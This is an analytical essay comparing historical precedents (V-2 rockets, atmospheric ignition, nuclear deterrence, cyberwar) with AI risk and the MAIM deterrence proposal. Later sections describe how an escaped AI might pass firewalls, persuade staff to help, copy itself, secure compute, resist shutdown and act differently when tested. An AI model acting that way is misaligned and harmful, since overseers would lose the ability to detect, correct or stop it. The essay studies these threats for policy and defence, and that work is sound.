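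The story was also only half right. Germany had around a hundred submarines by 1917, but Britain organised convoys and did not surrender. Conan Doyle seems to have expected the danger to come later. In February 1915, The New York Times' *Doyle Doesn't Fear Submarine Raids* reported him as saying that his story dealt with inventions of the future. "Danger!" was a dismissed warning that came true, at least in part, but other popular books of the period, such as William Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910*, warned of a German invasion of England that never happened.

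The British dispute over the V-2 rocket was about physics. The military history site Weapons and Warfare describes three positions among investigators in 1943. Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge, was fairly certain that Germany was developing a long-range rocket. The intelligence scientist R. V. Jones had an open mind. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, was convinced that such a rocket was not feasible. A report reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943) shows that by 26 June Jones had concluded that the evidence for a rocket was genuine and not planted. The first V-2 to hit London killed three people in September 1944, and Germany launched more than 3,000 in all.

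Phillips (2024), in *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government*, writes that the argument had centred on how heavy a warhead the rocket could carry. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, the rocket actually weighed nearly 13 tons, about nine of them alcohol and liquid oxygen, and its warhead weighed just under one. At the same ratio, a ten-ton warhead would have needed a rocket of about 130 tons. Some British estimates in 1943 put the warhead at several tons, and Cherwell had good reason to doubt that Germany could launch a rocket large enough to carry it. But a calculation that something is impossible covers only the designs considered, and he was wrong to rule out a smaller rocket with a different fuel.

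Sandys was right about the rocket, but the day before the first V-2 landed he announced that London's ordeal was over. During the same years, the Allies also feared a German atomic bomb, which Germany worked on but never built.

In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", an attack through computer networks that would cause physical destruction and kill people. Others had been predicting an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since 1991. The political scientist Thomas Rid disagreed in an article and a 2013 book, both called *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. Rid followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in holding that an act of war must be violent, be a means to an end, and serve a political purpose. No cyberattack on record met all three conditions, and Rid classed the recorded attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

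Hackers later cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in 2015, and the NotPetya malware did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017. No publicly known cyberattack has killed anywhere near as many people as the attack on Pearl Harbor, where more than 2,400 Americans died. Rid has been right so far, though partly because he defines war strictly, and a single attack could prove his book's title wrong. Panetta's warning can't be proved wrong because he gave no date. The comparison also drew attention to a single surprise attack, when most of the harm has come from continual theft, extortion and sabotage. Kennedy's advisers had used Pearl Harbor to make a moral point about surprise attacks, so one precedent can support quite different lessons.

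In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and set off the air around them, until the fire had gone round the world. Such a fire can spread only if

energy released by fusion > energy lost as radiation

Hans Bethe soon calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion. Even on assumptions that favoured ignition, they found that the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental data behind it.

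Physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because nitrogen nuclei follow known laws. Researchers have no comparable equation for predicting what an advanced AI system would do. The case is therefore a good precedent for taking a strange fear seriously, but not for expecting to settle it before the first trial.

### Arthur Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton, who directed part of the Manhattan Project, is supposed to have said he would stop the work if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, repeats this as fact without citing a source.

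The figure comes from the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who interviewed Compton and published her account in a Sunday magazine, *The American Weekly*, in March 1959. Compton had told the story three years earlier in a memoir, *Atomic Quest*, but without a number. He recalls agreeing with Robert Oppenheimer that nobody must make the bomb unless the physicists could show reliably that it would not explode the air or the sea. Bethe insisted in 1976 that there had never been any chance of igniting the atmosphere.

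The number does not fit the physics well either. The calculation compares two rates of energy, so its result is a ratio, not a probability. "Three in a million" could describe only the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, and neither Buck nor Compton explains how anyone would have estimated that so precisely. Buck may have accurately reported what Compton told her 17 years after the event, but an analyst who cites the figure as a precedent for how much AI risk society should accept is relying on one magazine article.

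### Choosing a reference class

Neustadt and May thought officials should consider several precedents before settling on one, as The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* points out. Forecasters go further and count outcomes across a whole reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried several reference classes for advanced AI, and the table gives some of his weighted averages.

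| Reference class | What he estimated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species, such as humans | Share of other species that died out because of it | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.005% |

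Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. He estimates that AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of humanity's resources. He calls the exercise rough and offers it as a starting point.

Even the figure for inventions depends on choices that the data cannot settle. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so a simple count gives zero. Freitas-Groff therefore uses a standard statistical correction, which adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. With n past inventions and no extinctions, the estimate becomes

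0.5 / (n + 1)

A list of seven threatening inventions gives an estimated extinction risk of about 6 percent, and a list of 81 gives 0.6 percent. The estimate therefore depends on whether the analyst thinks dynamite, gene editing and television belong on the list. Another common correction, which adds one hypothetical extinction and one hypothetical survival to the record, would nearly double both results.

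Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high or low number. That seems right. Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent is probably thinking of what humans did to mammoths, and an analyst can ask them why an AI system would be more like a competing species than an invention.

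### "Great-power war is unprecedented too"

Nuclear-armed great powers have never fought a full-scale war, yet CSIS has run dozens of war games about one and the Pentagon runs its own. People who want governments to prepare for loss of control of AI ask why a lack of precedent should rule out planning for that danger but not for a great-power war. They can also argue that governments rarely choose their crises. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that the attacks of September 2001 overturned George W. Bush's foreign policy and Russia's invasion of Ukraine overturned Joe Biden's hopes for stable relations with Moscow.

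This comparison refutes the argument that analysts should ignore anything that has not happened yet. It cannot establish more than that by itself, because an alien invasion is also unprecedented and hardly anyone wants the Pentagon to spend a week on it every year. A sceptic can answer that although the war as a whole would be new, analysts know a great deal about its parts.

| What analysts can study | War over Taiwan | Loss of control of AI |
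|---|---|---|
| Forces | Ships, aircraft and missiles that outsiders can mostly count | Abilities that change within months, in systems that companies may not have released |
| Geography | A strait about 130 km wide at its narrowest, with known ports and beaches | Potentially any networked computer with suitable chips |
| Motives | Beijing has openly claimed the island for decades | Disputed, and there may be no adversary at all |
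| Past cases | Many great-power wars and landings, before nuclear weapons or without their use | A few limited incidents, and accidents with other machines |
| Experiments | Tests of single weapons | Tests of the AI models themselves |

The sceptic is right about the first four rows, and they affect how far anyone can trust a game. The CSIS designers could base some of their rules on past landings, but a designer of a game about an escaped AI agent has no such record for deciding how often the agent gets past a firewall or talks an employee into helping it.

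The last row favours AI because researchers can put a real model in a closed environment and watch what it does, whereas they cannot run a small trial war between China and the United States. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, recommends studying rogue AI in realistic settings on a machine with no connection to other networks. The results could supply the missing rules, although a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

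The sceptic's argument about motives is also weaker than it looks, because the Taiwan games assume that China has decided to invade. Beijing's known ambitions help to justify playing the games but do little to determine who wins. On balance, the comparison is a good reason to hold exercises and games about loss of control, but it does not justify trusting their results as much as those of a well-documented game about Taiwan.

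### "Autonomous weapons were science fiction too"

The second comparison works best against people who dismiss a scenario by calling it "science fiction". Whether films have shown something similar has no bearing on whether engineers can build it. Israel's Harpy was already on sale when newspapers were still describing killer robots as a thing of the future, so anyone who had relied on the label would have missed it.

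Autonomous weapons are an imperfect analogy for losing control of an AI system because governments wanted the weapons. Officials funded them, engineers fixed what failed, and soldiers asked for better versions. Hardly anyone wants to lose control of an AI system, and whoever notices it happening will try to stop it. Predicting loss of control is therefore more like predicting that aircraft will crash than predicting that people will build them, and the effort that made aircraft faster also made crashes rarer.

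Unwanted outcomes still happen as side effects of things people want. Nobody wanted the Chernobyl reactor to explode in 1986 or the world's banks to fail in 2008. A better reference class for loss of control is accidents with technologies that people were eager to use, such as the aviation, nuclear and medical accidents that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite. Accidents are common in those fields, but disasters that nobody can contain are very rare. That record should reassure people about AI only to the extent that AI systems resemble those technologies.

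The use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine is a more useful comparison than the one about science fiction. Armies there let software finish attacks because jamming kept defeating their pilots, not because anybody thought less human control was good in itself. Passive loss of control would happen the same way, through decisions that each make sense to someone under pressure. The precedent supports only part of that scenario, since pilots in Ukraine still choose most of the targets.

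### The nuclear deterrence analogy

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither had a good reason to attack first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a counterpart for AI with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

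They argue that a country about to build superintelligence would give its rivals reason to fear for their survival, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and would put everybody in danger if it lost control. A rival would therefore sabotage the project, at first by secretly spoiling the model's training and eventually perhaps by bombing the data centres. Since each country would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

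Critics soon asked how a rival would know when to act. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, and even then some officials in Washington refused to believe the evidence. Iskander Rehman, who recounts this in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. He also notes that Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb's power instantly, while AI may take years to change the balance of power, and that private companies lead the work on AI. He adds that nuclear security is essentially about controlling people, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

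Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised another problem, which concerns incentives. If a country gives up its project, it loses the project. If a rival sabotages it, the country also loses the project, so the threat may give it little reason to stop. Suppose that success is worth V, that the rival's sabotage will succeed with probability p, and that sabotage costs the country an extra C on top of the lost project. Leaving aside the cost of the work itself, the country does better by racing if

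(1 − p) × V > p × C

When C is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. When C equals V, stopping is better if sabotage is more likely than not to succeed. MAIM therefore deters a determined country only if the attacks would also hurt it in other ways, such as by starting a war, and a threat of war is less credible. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

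Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a rival down, since a country that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection. They propose deterring fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. They think this research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to react. They also argue that threats don't need exact thresholds. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested the limit.

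Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) say that its parallel with mutual assured destruction (MAD) was only "pedagogical". MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM means acting before the rival succeeds, which they compare with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This distinction answers critics who complain that MAIM lacks some feature of MAD. But it also gives up the nuclear analogy's best evidence, the absence of nuclear war since 1945, because a peace that rested on retaliation is weak evidence about a policy of prevention. The relevant comparison becomes attacks on other countries' weapons programmes, which have a mixed record. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, for instance, and Iraq went on to pursue a bomb in secret.

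The two sides also draw opposite advice from the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid hardening their AI projects against attack, so that each remains exposed to the other. Mazarr says this reverses the logic of MAD, because peace depended on missiles that could survive a first strike. He wants countries to disperse and protect their AI systems and to promise not to attack each other's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War to recommend resilience.

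The analogy with MAD gives both sides some support, because under MAD cities were exposed and weapons were protected. Whether an AI project should be exposed depends on which of the two it resembles. Exposure encourages caution if the project is like a city, which a country would hate to lose, but it tempts the other side to strike first in a crisis if the project is like an unprotected missile. A data centre that runs a country's hospitals and designs its weapons is like both, and the Cold War offers no precedent for that. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that protection has a danger too. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a country that still wanted to stop one could threaten only missile strikes.

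American policy may be moving away from MAIM in any case. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks a national AI deterrence strategy tenth in importance among its proposals. Under this strategy, the United States would try to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI by committing in advance to responses such as economic sanctions. If it succeeded, it would remove the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends.

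### Deterring an AI that nobody controls

All of these proposals try to influence governments. Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work on a rogue AI itself, even one that tried to preserve itself, because it would probably lack a human adversary's incentives. Sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs might stop working once the AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power and energy.

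The argument is persuasive about punishment, since a rogue AI would have no population, territory or economy to threaten. It is less persuasive about motive, because an AI that wants to preserve itself has something to lose and might well respond to a threat of being switched off. But that threat would be hard to carry out if copies were running in places nobody had found. Deterrence would then fail because nobody could carry out the threat, not because the AI could not understand it. This makes finding and shutting down copies more valuable than working out what an AI fears.

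Strategists also distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, which means convincing an adversary that its attempt would fail. Denial suits this problem better, because good security measures work even if they don't persuade the adversary. Most of the Los Alamos recommendations are forms of denial. Besides the isolated test machine, Generous and colleagues want teams and equipment ready before an AI escapes, and more secrecy about how people would detect and fight one. Developers train AI models on public writing, which includes plans for catching an escaped AI, and the Los Alamos group likens this to handing an enemy the war plans. Secrecy would also keep outside researchers from finding faults in those plans, a drawback the group does not discuss.
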